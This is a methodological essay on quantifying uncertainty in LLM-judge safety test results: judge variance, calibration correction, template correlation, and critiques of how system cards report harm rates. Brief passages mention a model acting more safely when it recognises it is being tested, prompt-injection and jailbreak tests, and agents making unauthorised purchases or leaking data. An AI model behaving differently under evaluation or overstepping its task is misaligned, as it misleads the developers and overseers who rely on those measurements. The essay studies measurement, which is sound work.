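| Source | Share of the variance of one label | Share of the variance of the average | Number that divides it in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
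| Judge's overall strictness | Not counted | 43.8% | 3 judges |
| Item, within a hazard category | 17.9% | 20.8% | 141 items |
| Item × judge | 44.2% | 16.7% | 141 × 3 |
| Wording × judge | At most 1.2% | 12.4% | 5 × 3 |
| Item × wording | 4.0% | Under 5% | 141 × 5 |
| Repeats and leftover noise | 28.5% | Under 1% | 50,760 labels |

The two sets of shares are consistent. Two labels differ mostly because judges disagree about particular responses, but much of that disagreement averages out over 141 items. A judge's overall strictness explains less than 1% of the variance of one label (calculated from the two columns), yet it dominates the variance of the average because it is averaged over only three judges. A developer who read only the first column would miss this main source of uncertainty in the average.

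In both versions, temperature and the main effect of wording are negligible. Messing concludes that extra judges reduce the uncertainty more than extra wordings or items. That is correct for a panel of three judges with five wordings, but most safety tests use one judge with one wording. In the formula, going from the full design to that one multiplies the judge term and the item-by-judge term by 3, and the wording-by-judge term by 15. If the variance of the full design is 100, the contributions become:

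- 186 from the wording-by-judge interaction
- 131 from the judge's overall strictness
- 50 from the item-by-judge interaction
- 21 from the items

The interaction between wording and judge is now the largest source of uncertainty. Changing the wording of the instructions makes some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the main effect of wording is negligible. For a test with a single judge, the wording matters about as much as the choice of judge.

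These figures also imply that the standard error at least doubles. This is consistent with Messing's own projection that three judges with three wordings and no repeats would lower the standard error of the single-judge test by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design would lower it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost. A laboratory with money for nine labels per response would therefore do better to spend it on different judges and wordings than on nine repeats.

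The April analysis gives a safe rate of 94.2% with a standard error of 1.4 points. Its formula has no term for the judges' overall strictness. If strictness accounts for 43.8% of the total variance, including it raises the standard error to about 1.9 points. The formula then implies that a judge's average rate differs from the panel's by about 2 points, and that each wording moves a given judge by about another 2.5 points. These differences are large relative to the average harm rate, which was only about 6%.

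Messing tested what happens when an evaluator uses only one of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature and calculates an ordinary interval. In the April analysis, the ordinary standard errors were 43% smaller on average than those from the full framework. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the average of all 45 combinations in 36 of 45 cases (80%), compared with 42 (93%) for the full framework's wider intervals. Since the combinations share three judges and one set of responses, they are not 45 independent trials, and the true coverage could be quite different. The finding that ordinary intervals have lower coverage is more certain than the size of the gap.

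### How far the result holds

The shares depend on the scale of the analysis. Messing's main model treats the labels 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers, which is a rough approximation when 94% of them are the same. As a check, the April analysis used a logistic model, which works with the logarithm of the odds that a label is "safe". On that scale, the item-by-judge share was 87% instead of 44%.

The 87% item-by-judge share mostly reflects how consistent each judge is with itself, rather than greater disagreement between judges. A logistic model fixes the noise variance at π²/3, or about 3.3, so the reported noise share of 1.8% implies that the item-by-judge effects have a standard deviation of nearly 13 on the log-odds scale. An effect that large turns an even chance into near certainty. Each judge therefore almost always gives a particular response the same label, and the judges' labels differ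 on some responses. The 87% is not a share of the uncertainty in the safe rate, so it does not belong in an uncertainty budget.

The choice of judges changes the shares as well. Messing had three groups of three judges label the same 24 responses.

| Judges | Item × judge share of one label's variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% |
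| Three open models | 28.3% |

The stronger commercial models disagreed most, so stronger judges do not necessarily agree more. But the first group's share was 44% on the 141 responses and 24% on these 24, which suggests that the shares depend heavily on a few borderline responses. With a safe rate of 94%, even the larger set would contain only about eight unsafe responses. The 141 responses are also less independent than the model assumes, because they come from 36 prompts with up to four responses each.

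Three judges are too few to measure how much judges differ. If judges' average rates follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Messing also divides the squared differences among the judges by three instead of two. Dividing by three correctly describes the variance among these three judges, but on average it understates the variance among judges in general by a third.

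The experiment leaves out one source of uncertainty, the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Messing varied the temperature of the judges but not of the tested models, and each model answered each prompt only once. The small share for repeats therefore measures only how consistently judges relabel a saved response.

A crossed design measures precision but not accuracy, which is its most important limit. If all three judges miss the same kind of harm, they agree, and the design records no variance. The audits of safety judges suggest that shared mistakes are common.

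In another of Messing's experiments, language models classified 50 responses about state institutions as propaganda or not, and nine people labelled the same responses. A single combination of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this only to 80.2%, which left about a fifth of the labels wrong. Disagreement among the models still helped to identify likely errors. The models were right on every response in the third on which they varied least, and on 55% in the third on which they varied most. A laboratory could use this disagreement to decide which responses people should read, as long as it also samples some on which the judges agree.

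### Are judges and wordings fixed or random?

Whether a difference between judges counts as uncertainty depends on the quantity being measured. Messing calls judges fixed but still includes their variance in the interval, so the interval applies to judges outside the panel. It is too wide for the panel itself, and in simulations it covered the panel's average 99% to 100% of the time.

A developer could have any of three quantities in mind:

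| Quantity reported | Judge | Line in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate of one named judge with one wording | Fixed | None for the choice of judge |
| Flag rate that a typical judge would give | Random | Variance among judges and wordings |
| Harm rate by human labels | Fixed, with a correction | Uncertainty of its sensitivity and specificity |

The third is the harm rate θ, and the variance among judges is mostly the wrong entry for its uncertainty budget. Suppose one judge has a specificity of 98% and flags 3.0% of responses, while another has a specificity of 96% and flags 5.0%. If both have a sensitivity of 90%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 1.14% for the first and 1.16% for the second. Correcting each judge separately nearly eliminates the 2-point difference between them. A budget that included both that difference and the uncertainty of the correction would count the same effect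 twice.

When a developer has no human labels, the variance among judges gives a rough Type B estimate of how far the judge might be off. The estimate is probably too small, because it leaves out errors that all the judges share.

Treating judges as random also requires deciding which judges belong to the population. In Anand's experiment, the limit on reliability depended on this decision as well as on the benchmark. The experiment compared 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration, using nine judges that gave scores from 0 to 5. The generalizability coefficient here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the systems. With a single judge and questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, the coefficient could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the test had. When Anand dropped a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate,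 the limit rose to 0.80.

The limit exists because judges favour different systems. If one judge scores two models, its overall strictness cancels in the difference, but any leniency towards one of the models does not. Adding questions does not shrink this system-by-judge interaction. With all nine judges in the population and unlimited questions, a difference between two systems scored by one judge would be detectable only if it were at least 0.40 to 1.09 points on the 5-point scale, depending on the question set. Anand's task was answer quality, not safety, and Messing's model has no such interaction. Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen is an example of the same effect, since a judge accepted far more of one model's correct answers than of the other's.

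Studies also differ on which prompt wordings belong to the population. Messing allows only rephrasings that keep the task, answer format and style of reasoning the same, and would treat a switch to step-by-step reasoning as a separate design choice because it may change what the test measures. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) instead treats three prompts as samples from a wider set of strategies: a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates document retrieval. It finds that the choice among them contributes little variance.

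A single faulty wording can greatly increase the share of variance that comes from wording. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded that wording because it was not equivalent to the others, which is reasonable, but real evaluators also write faulty instructions. Even among sound wordings, the choice has some effect. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* tested 48 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 with two open judges and found a prompt effect distinguishable from zero for both judges.

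For a published harm rate, the simplest course is to treat the wording as part of the judge and calibrate that exact combination.

### Do repeated runs matter or not?

Larsen generated new responses and found that the verdict can change between runs for a fifth of individual prompts. Messing had judges relabel saved responses and found that repeats contribute less than 1% of the variance in an average taken over 50,760 labels. These results are compatible because they describe different things.

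For Llama on Larsen's 876 prompts, output randomness adds at most 0.9 points to the uncertainty of one run, and averaging five runs would cut that to 0.4. In Messing's experiment, changing the judge typically moves the rate by about 2 points, and averaging more runs would not reduce that. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so this comparison is only approximate.

The two sources also enter a budget differently. If the prompts are unrelated, the ordinary standard error of the flag rate from one run covers both the judge's randomness and the model's, so neither needs its own line. The choice of judge and wording affects every label in the test, so the ordinary standard error does not include it. The developer has to account for it separately, by calibrating against human labels or, if there are none, by running a crossed experiment.

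## A full budget, worked line by line

The budget for the base example had three lines, one for the apparent harm rate and one for each of the judge's error rates. It assumed that the prompts were unrelated and that everyone agreed on what counts as harmful. The budget below drops both assumptions, and all its numbers are invented.

### The measurand in one sentence

The measurand comes first because it determines which lines the table needs. For this test, it is the share of replies that give meaningful help with a request the developer's policy forbids. It covers every single-message English prompt that the test team could have written from templates like its own, with one reply to each from version 2.1 of the model, run at temperature 1 with no system prompt.

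The model version, system prompt and temperature are fixed, so they don't need lines in the budget. The prompts need a line because the sentence covers templates the team never wrote, and the definition of harm needs one because "meaningful help" is vague.

The total depends on which rate the developer wants to report. If the developer wanted the rate for only the 1,000 prompts in the set, and those prompts varied like the earlier invented set in which 100 prompts elicit harm 30% of the time, the combined standard uncertainty would be 1.01 points instead of the 1.21 calculated below.

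Piano lists where a laboratory should look for sources of uncertainty: the instrument, the environment, the operator, the workpiece and the method. In a safety test, these correspond roughly to the judge, the model's settings, the human labellers, the prompts and responses, and the correction formula.

### Filling in the lines

The measurement model is the Rogan-Gladen formula with one extra term:

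θ = (p + q0 − 1)/J + δ

Here δ is the shift in the harm rate that a stricter or more lenient reading of the policy would cause. Its best estimate is zero, so it adds uncertainty without changing the result. JCGM does the same for a voltmeter, modeling the maker's accuracy limits as a correction with an expected value of zero.

| Input | Evidence | Type | Standard uncertainty (points) | Coefficient | Contribution (points) | Share of variance |
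|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent harm rate, p | 30 of 1,000 flagged; 50 templates of 20 prompts, ρ = 0.05 | A, with ρ from B | 0.75 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Specificity, q0 | 392 of 400 passed | A | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 42% |
| Sensitivity, q1 | 90 of 100 flagged | A | 3.00 | −0.013 | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Definition of harm, δ | Limits of ± 0.6 points, rectangular | B | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 8% |
| **Combined** | | | | | **1.21** | |
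| **Expanded (k = 2)** | | | | | **2.4** | |

The corrected harm rate is still 1.14%, now with an expanded uncertainty of 2.4 points.

If the prompts were unrelated, the first line would contribute 0.61 points. Here 50 templates supply 20 prompts each, and an intraclass correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. With this many prompts per template, even a weak correlation raises the contribution to 0.86 points, because the contribution scales with the square root of the design effect.

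The developer could estimate ρ from the 50 templates, but the estimate would be poor. JCGM notes that even with normally distributed data, a standard deviation calculated from 50 observations is uncertain by about 10%, and one from 10 observations by 24%. Thirty flags spread over 50 templates are far from normally distributed, so the uncertainty would be larger. The developer instead took ρ from earlier tests, which makes it a Type B input. That is no reason to trust it less, since JCGM holds that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation based on few independent observations.

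The choice of ρ still has a large effect on the combined uncertainty, which would be 1.06 points with a ρ of zero and 1.76 with the 0.28 calculated earlier for translated maths problems. A developer who takes ρ from other data should publish the combined uncertainty for a range of ρ values.

The lines for specificity and sensitivity are the same as in the base example.

For the definition line, suppose two members of the policy team relabel the calibration set, one reading the definition as strictly as its wording allows and the other as leniently. The corrected rate falls by 0.6 points under the strict reading and rises by 0.6 under the lenient one. Dividing 0.6 by √3 gives 0.35. Changing very few labels can cause a shift of about this size. If the lenient reader relabeled two of the judge's eight false alarms as harmful, the corrected rate would rise from 1.14% to 1.68%.

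In practice, limits are often asymmetric around the estimate because a harm rate cannot fall below zero. JCGM's simplest approximation for such limits is a rectangular distribution with the same total width. If the strict reading lowered the rate by 0.4 points and the lenient one raised it by 1.6, the standard uncertainty would be 2.0/√12, or 0.58 points.

If the developer can state the two readings and publishes a separate rate for each, this line drops out of the budget, and the combined uncertainty of a rate like this one falls to 1.16 points.

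### From the table to an upper bound

The interval from the table runs from −1.3% to 3.6%. As in the base example, the lower end is impossible, so the result is better stated as an estimate with an upper bound. The Monte Carlo method gives one in five steps:

1. Draw p from a beta distribution with parameters 16.4 and 498.4. These are the 30 flags and 970 passes, each divided by the design effect of 1.95, plus one.
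2. Draw the specificity from a beta distribution with parameters 393 and 9, and the sensitivity from one with parameters 91 and 11.
3. Apply the Rogan-Gladen formula and add a random number between −0.6 and +0.6 points.
4. Discard the result if it is negative.
5. Repeat until about a million results remain, sort them, and read off the value that 95% of them fall below.

The procedure discards about 19% of the draws. The developer can report a corrected harm rate of 1.1% with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3.3%, or a harmless rate of 98.9% that is probably at least 96.7%. The developer should also state that the 1.1% comes from the formula, because the remaining draws average about 1.5%.

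Dividing the counts by the design effect is a shortcut that treats the 1,000 related prompts as 513 unrelated ones. A developer with the full data can instead resample whole templates in step 1, if enough templates contain flags.

Step 3 is also a simplification. If a draw gives a harm rate of 0.3%, a strict reading cannot lower it by 0.6 points, so the limits for δ should depend on the rate drawn, which nested sampling can handle. In *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) developed a nested method for measurements in which a trained model turns instrument readings into the result, such as the charge left in a battery. For each set of input values they draw, they make many further draws from the distribution of the model's own error, then pool the results to get the interval. They warn that without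 the inner draws the interval can be too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty of the readings. For a safety rate, the outer draws would supply the error rates and the flag rate, and the inner draws would supply δ.

### A published analysis that resamples both

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows how resampling the test data and the judge's error rates together affects an interval. The study estimated how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism. The reviews, some by people and some by three language models, covered 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of criticisms matched. On a calibration set of 164 hand-labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 matches (87.1% sensitivity) and rejected 91 of 94 non-matches (96.8% specificity).

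Kim and colleagues calculated the intervals from 10,000 repetitions. In each one, they resampled the 82 papers with replacement, pooled their pairs and recalculated the raw match rate. They then drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the calibration counts, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. Pairs from one paper are related, and resampling whole papers accounts for this, as resampling templates would in a safety test.

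| Reviewers compared | Pairs of criticisms | Raw match rate | Corrected match rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 19,901 | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A person and a model | 23,642 | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different models | 4,329 | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

If the 19,901 pairs were independent and the judge perfect, the interval for two people would be about ± 0.3 points. The actual interval is more than ten times as wide, mainly because the calibration set has only 94 non-matching pairs. By the propagation formula, this small sample alone contributes a standard uncertainty of about 2.1 points. Hand-labelling a few hundred more non-matching pairs would have narrowed the interval considerably, while comparing more reviews would have barely changed it.

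The correction nearly halves the lowest rate and leaves the highest almost unchanged. With these error rates, misses and false alarms cancel at a true match rate of about 20%, which is close to the rate for two models.

The intervals are probably still too narrow. The 164 calibration pairs come from only 32 papers, but the binomial draws treat them as independent. None of the pairs compares two people's criticisms, so the judge's error rates may not apply to the first row, where the result depends most on specificity. Kim and colleagues call the assumption that they do apply "plausible but untested", and their procedure has no term for it. Their main finding, that models repeat one another far more than people do, is much more secure. People could overlap to a similar degree only if the judge missed at least 70% of the matches between their criticisms, and it missed 13% in the calibration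 set. A lower specificity on human pairs would only reduce the corrected rate for people.

Kim and colleagues also set negative results to zero, whereas the recipe above discards them. In the invented budget, setting them to zero would lower the upper bound by about 0.1 points. The difference would be larger if more draws were negative, so a developer should state which rule they used.

### What not to count twice

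A source of randomness that a developer has measured belongs on its own line in the table only if the other lines do not already include its effect. The scatter of the observed flags already reflects anything that varied independently from one response to the next, so giving such a source its own line would count it twice.

The randomness of the model's output, which Wang calls prediction noise, is the easiest component to count twice. With one response per prompt, the variance p(1 − p)/n already includes it, and the design effect adds only the variance due to shared templates. If the prompts were like the earlier invented set, a separate line for prediction noise would contribute 0.52 points and wrongly raise the combined uncertainty from 1.21 to 1.32 points.

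Laboratories can make this mistake because their own budgets usually include a line for repeatability. When someone weighs one bag of flour ten times, the scatter comes only from the randomness of weighing. In a safety test with 1,000 different prompts, the scatter comes from both the differences between prompts and the randomness of the replies.

The combined uncertainty also already includes the judge's own randomness, because chance verdicts affected both the number of flags in the first run and the number of errors in the calibration set. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore average rates over verdicts that can vary between runs. Suppose the developer runs the judge again on the saved responses and 2% of the verdicts change. By the earlier formula for repeated runs, this corresponds to 0.32 points in the flag rate, or 0.36 after dividing by J. Adding it would raise the combined uncertainty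 to 1.27, but it would count the same randomness twice.

This holds only if the judge had the same settings on the calibration set and in the test. Otherwise the corrected rate could be biased, and adding a line for random scatter would not fix that. The developer would have to rerun the judge on the calibration set with the test settings, which needs no new human labels. The same applies if the test uses a majority of several verdicts and the calibration set uses only one, because the majority vote is in effect a different judge.

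A developer can safely average several verdicts on the same answer, but must not count each verdict as a separate answer. Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times on every test answer and averaged the five verdicts before calculating λ, the weight that PPI++ gives to the judge. Counting the verdicts separately would have made the test set look five times as large and pushed λ too high.

Differences between judges also need no line in the budget if each judge is calibrated separately. The two judges in the earlier example flagged 3.0% and 5.0% of responses, but their corrected rates were almost the same. Adding the standard deviation of their flag rates, 1.4 points, would raise the combined uncertainty to 1.86 points, even though the correction has already removed that difference.

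A second calibrated judge is still useful as a check. If the two corrected rates were far apart compared with their uncertainties, the measurement model would be missing something, such as a drop in one judge's specificity on the tested model's responses. JCGM requires the laboratory to add inputs when the data show that the measurement model is inadequate. The budget line would then describe the suspected cause, with limits based on evidence, instead of the raw spread between judges.

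### Comparing two models

Suppose the judge flags 5.0% of a second model's responses. Its corrected harm rate is 3.41%, which is 2.27 points above the first model's. Squaring and adding the two combined uncertainties would treat the results as independent, but they are not if the tests share a calibration set or prompts. The general propagation law, as Piano gives it, has an additional term for every pair of related inputs: twice the product of their coefficients and their covariance. For a difference, this becomes

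u²(θB − θA) = u²(θA) + u²(θB) − 2·cov(θA, θB)

The covariance term has a minus sign because the two rates enter the difference with opposite signs. In an average of two rates, the term would have a plus sign and the shared errors would add up.

The covariance has two parts. The first comes from the shared calibration set. Each error rate adds the product of the two models' contributions in the budget table, which is 0.79 × 0.77 for specificity and 0.04 × 0.12 for sensitivity, for a total of 0.61 squared points. The second part comes from the shared prompts and equals r·u(pA)·u(pB)/J², where r is the correlation between the two models' flag rates across the test. With r = 0.5, it is 0.47.

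The table assumes the same design effect of 1.95 for both models and for the covariance, and it leaves out the definition line.

| What the two tests share | Standard uncertainty of the difference (points) | Difference with k = 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.78 | 2.3 ± 3.6 |
| Calibration set | 1.39 | 2.3 ± 2.8 |
| Calibration set and prompts | 1.00 | 2.3 ± 2.0 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, so the conclusion that the second model is more harmful depends on the covariance terms, and especially on r. If r were 0.2, which is plausible for rare harmful responses, the standard uncertainty would be 1.25 points and the interval would include zero.

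It is better to measure r through the data than to assume it. Fiedler recommends subtracting the two verdicts on each prompt and calculating the variance of those differences directly. Estimating each variance and covariance separately can even produce a negative total when the models are highly correlated. With a shared calibration set and unrelated prompts, the squared uncertainty is

(variance of the paired differences)/(n·J²) + (pB − pA)²·[u²(q0) + u²(q1)]/J⁴

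If the prompts come from templates, the developer would average the paired differences within each template and use the scatter of the 50 averages to estimate the uncertainty. A bootstrap can do the same by drawing the same templates for both models in every round.

The second term of the formula, the calibration term, contributes a standard uncertainty of only 0.08 points in this example. It is zero when the two flag rates are equal, because an error in J only rescales the difference between them. It grows quickly when the judge is weak. If J halved with everything else unchanged, the test term's standard uncertainty would double and the calibration term's would quadruple.

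The definition line's effect on the difference is harder to predict. If a strict reading lowered both rates by 0.6 points, the line would cancel and the difference would not change. If it halved both rates, the difference would halve to about 1.1 points, although the second model would still be more harmful. The developer can check which is closer to the truth by relabelling responses from both models.

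None of these terms covers differences in the judge's error rates between the two models. In Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen on maths questions, Gemma's corrected accuracy was off by 7.3 points. By Fiedler's bias formula, about 5.4 of those points came from applying the judge's error rates on Qwen to Gemma, and the rest came from chance variation in the calibration set. Suppose the judge's specificity in the invented comparison could be up to one point higher or lower on the second model than on the first. A rectangular distribution for that difference would contribute 0.63 points and raise the standard uncertainty from 1.00 to 1.18 points. The interval would become 2.3 ± 2.4 points, which includes zero.

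### Deciding what to improve

The contributions add as squares, so reducing a small one barely changes the total. The developer can recalculate the table for each possible improvement before paying for any of them. The row for repeated responses again assumes that the prompts resemble the earlier invented set.

| Change to the test | Combined standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.21 |
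| 300 more harmful calibration items | 1.21 |
| A definition precise enough to remove its line | 1.16 |
| Ten responses to each prompt instead of one | 1.11 |
| Unlimited prompts from the same 50 templates | 1.06 |
| 50 more templates with 20 prompts each | 1.05 |
| 1,200 more harmless calibration items | 1.00 |
| 50 more templates and 1,200 more harmless items | 0.80 |

Adding harmful calibration items does not visibly reduce the total uncertainty, because sensitivity contributes so little to it. Quadrupling the harmless items is the most effective single change. Doubling the number of templates helps almost as much, and slightly more than generating unlimited prompts from the existing templates would. With a ρ of 0.05, even unlimited prompts from 50 templates give only as much precision as 1,000 unrelated prompts.

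This limits a planning method that Lee and colleagues suggest. They note that judging more responses costs very little, so a laboratory can make the test set very large, treat its uncertainty as zero, and calculate how many calibration labels it needs for an interval of a given length. This works when the prompts are unrelated. With 50 templates, the apparent harm rate would still contribute 0.61 points of uncertainty however many responses the judge labelled, so the calculation would give an interval that is too short.

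The best balance between templates and labels depends on what they cost. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget of money gives, for this example,

harmless labels per template ≈ 2.6 × √(cost of a template/cost of a label)

where the cost of a template includes writing and checking its 20 prompts. If a template costs as much as 25 labels, the developer should buy 13 harmless labels per template, or 650 for 50 templates. The present design has only eight per template, so the next money should go to labels. If a template cost as much as four labels, the best ratio would be about five, and new templates would be the better purchase.

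A budget can also show that a different method would be better. Suppose people labelled ten random responses from each template, 500 in total, and the developer did not use the judge. With the same ρ and the same definition line, the combined standard uncertainty of the harm rate would be 0.67 points. That is lower than in every row of the table, including the last, which needs 1,700 labels. The judge's added uncertainty is justified only if the developer can reuse the calibration set for several models or needs fast results between rounds of human labelling.

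None of these plans can bring the expanded uncertainty below 0.7 points, because the definition line would remain even with perfect labels and unlimited templates. JCGM advises collecting more data when a rectangular line like this one contributes a large share of the uncertainty. Here the useful data are labellers' reasons for disagreeing, which can help the policy team write a tighter rule.

### What the budget cannot hold

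The table omits some sources of uncertainty that the developer could add. The most important is that the specificity measured on the calibration set may not apply to this model's responses. If earlier audits suggest that it might be off by up to one point in either direction, a rectangular distribution contributes 0.65 points and raises the combined uncertainty from 1.21 to 1.38. Labels on this model's own responses would be better evidence than a guess. Even then, Fiedler notes, a mismatch between the calibration responses and the test responses can bias the correction without affecting the diagnostics J and ΔJ.

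Other doubts have no defensible limits. A judge may fail on a kind of harmful reply missing from the calibration set, and that set cannot show how common such replies are. Attackers may also invent a method unlike any of the templates. The measurand covers prompts from similar templates, so a correct result can still be of little use for predicting how the new attack will perform.

The budget does not cover mistakes either. If a programming error drops every response that is too long for the judge, the remaining counts look normal and nothing in the table reveals the error. JCGM states that measures of uncertainty do not account for mistakes in recording or analysing data, and that small mistakes can look like random variation. It adds that the framework cannot replace "critical thinking, intellectual honesty and professional skill".

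A model that behaves differently when it is being tested poses a harder problem. If it recognises test prompts and refuses them more carefully, its harm rate in ordinary use will be higher than the measured rate. Resampling the templates, repeating the responses and relabelling the calibration set would not reveal this gap, because every response in the data comes from the test. To estimate the gap, the developer would need people to label a random sample of responses from ordinary use and compare them with test responses to similar requests. Without that comparison, the developer should define the measurand as the model's harm rate under test conditions.

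## Published reports: what papers and system cards include and leave out

Developers publish many of their safety rates in system cards, the documents they release with a new model. The table compares what an uncertainty budget needs with what is reported for eight results from two cards, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Not stated" means the developer's description of the test omits the item.

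| Test | Prompts or tasks | Runs of each | What decides the label | Interval beside the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmful requests | Not stated | With and without thinking | Not stated | ±, not defined |
| Anthropic: election requests | 300 | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic: malicious coding requests | 61 | 10 | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic: malicious computer use | 112 | With and without thinking | Not stated | None |
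| Anthropic: attacks hidden in web pages | 129 | 10 | A program checks the outcome | None |
| OpenAI: known jailbreaks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 95% |
| OpenAI: hidden instructions | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 attempts | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI: simulated coding work | Over 54,000 | Not stated | A judgement of the model's written reasoning | None |

Neither developer gives a judge's sensitivity or specificity for any of these results, and neither corrects a rate for judge error. These omissions matter least for the web-page test, because a program in the test environment checks whether each attack worked. For the other tests, a reader can fill in at most the first line of a budget. In the invented budget, the lines for the judge and the definition of harm made up half the variance.

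### What the ± covers

Anthropic does not define the ± in its reported rates, but it is almost certainly half the width of an ordinary 95% interval. On requests about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5 has a harmless rate of 99.95% (± 0.09%) on claude.ai. The harm rate is therefore 0.05%, and the ± is nearly twice as large. One standard error could not be that large. A single harmful response among n gives a harm rate of 1/n and a standard error of almost exactly 1/n, and with more harmful responses the standard error is normally smaller than the rate. But 1.96 standard errors from a single harmful response would fit the reported ± well. The resulting interval extends to 100.04%, which is impossible for a rate.

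With that settled, we can work out how many independent responses would produce each ± on the general test of harmful requests.

| Model, without a system prompt | Harmless rate | Modes tested | Responses implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% (± 0.15%) | Both | 55,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% (± 0.13%) | Both | 56,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% (± 0.13%) | Both | 51,000 |
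| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | Thinking only | 26,000 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20%) | Thinking only | 27,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.86% (± 0.24%) | Thinking only | 26,000 |

The implied sample size doubles when Anthropic pools responses with and without thinking. Both modes probably used the same prompts. If so, the formula treats two responses to one prompt as if they came from two unrelated prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals like these were too wide for estimating the rate on the prompts in a set and too narrow for estimating it on new prompts.

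Using several languages could also widen the uncertainty. If every request appears in all seven languages and both modes, each one supplies 14 related responses. If their correlation is 0.28, as in the translated maths problems, the ± 0.15 for Sonnet 5 would become about ± 0.32. The fall of one percentage point from Sonnet 4.6 would still be clearly larger than sampling noise, but the wider ± would still not include judge error.

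Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, is harder to interpret. The harmless rate without a system prompt is 94.67% (± 0.73%), which implies about 3,600 responses. The rate on claude.ai is 99.53% (± 0.08%), which implies about 28,000. Anthropic may have run far fewer prompts in the first case, or it may have switched to a formula that allows for related prompts. How readers should interpret the earlier cards depends on which explanation is right, and Anthropic could have clarified this in a sentence under the table.

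### A perfect score and its missing interval

In Anthropic's child safety results, Sonnet 5 has a harmless rate of 99.95% (± 0.05%), and three other models have 100% with no ±. The ordinary formula doesn't give a meaningful margin of error when there are no failures, but a reader could easily take the missing ± as a sign of certainty.

The election test's sample size is reported, so the missing uncertainty can be calculated. Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to all 300 harmful prompts. By the rule for samples with no failures, its harm rate on similar prompts could be as high as 1.0%. Fable 5 scored 99.33%, which corresponds to two failures in 300 and gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.1% to 2.4% for its harm rate. The two scores are compatible with equal harm rates.

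OpenAI is more careful in how it describes zero results. In one test, researchers planted a shortcut in a hacking exercise to see whether a model would attack systems outside its assignment. GPT-6 Astra never did, but OpenAI warns that a rate of zero does not establish that the model would respect every such boundary in real use. An upper bound on the rate would make that warning more precise for similar exercises, but the written warning would still be needed for situations unlike the test.

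Small nonzero rates have the same problem. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic office software and counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It reports that a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation reduced the rate further, from 3.4% to 3.0%. If the two rates came from independent sets of tasks, each set would need about 15,500 tasks for the difference to be two standard errors from zero. OpenAI does not give the number of tasks alongside the result. The reduction may be real, especially since it was much larger for the three older models, but the two rates alone aren't enough to establish that.

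### Sixty-one prompts, ten runs each

Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and ran each one 10 times. The model refused 92.37% of the time. No whole number of refusals out of 610 gives that percentage (563 would give 92.30% and 564 would give 92.46%), so Anthropic must have dropped some runs or averaged them in another way.

The standard error depends on how alike the 10 runs of each prompt are. If all 610 runs are independent, it is √(0.9237 × 0.0763/610), or 1.1 points. If every run of a prompt gives the same result, the test has only 61 independent observations and the standard error is 3.4 points. For cases in between, the standard error can be calculated from the design effect.

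| Correlation between runs of a prompt | Standard error (points) | Half-width with k = 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.55 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The upper half of that range is more plausible. In Larsen's experiment, repeated runs of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 imply a correlation of at least about 0.55. Sonnet 5 is a very different model, but it would also have a high correlation if it refused most malicious requests every time and complied with a few every time.

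Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic's main comparison supports its statement that Sonnet 5 does significantly better than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 refused 76.60% of the time, 15.8 points less often than Sonnet 5. Even if all runs of a prompt agree, the standard error of the difference is 6.4 points, so the gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

The scores in the table don't reliably separate the top two models. Anthropic prints the best score (96.21%, Mythos Preview) in bold and underlines the second best (95.24%, Opus 4.8), with a note that neither marking accounts for the margin of error. The difference is 1.0 point, and its standard error is about 1.2 points even if all the runs are independent. All the models answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison might separate the top two, but that requires results for each prompt.

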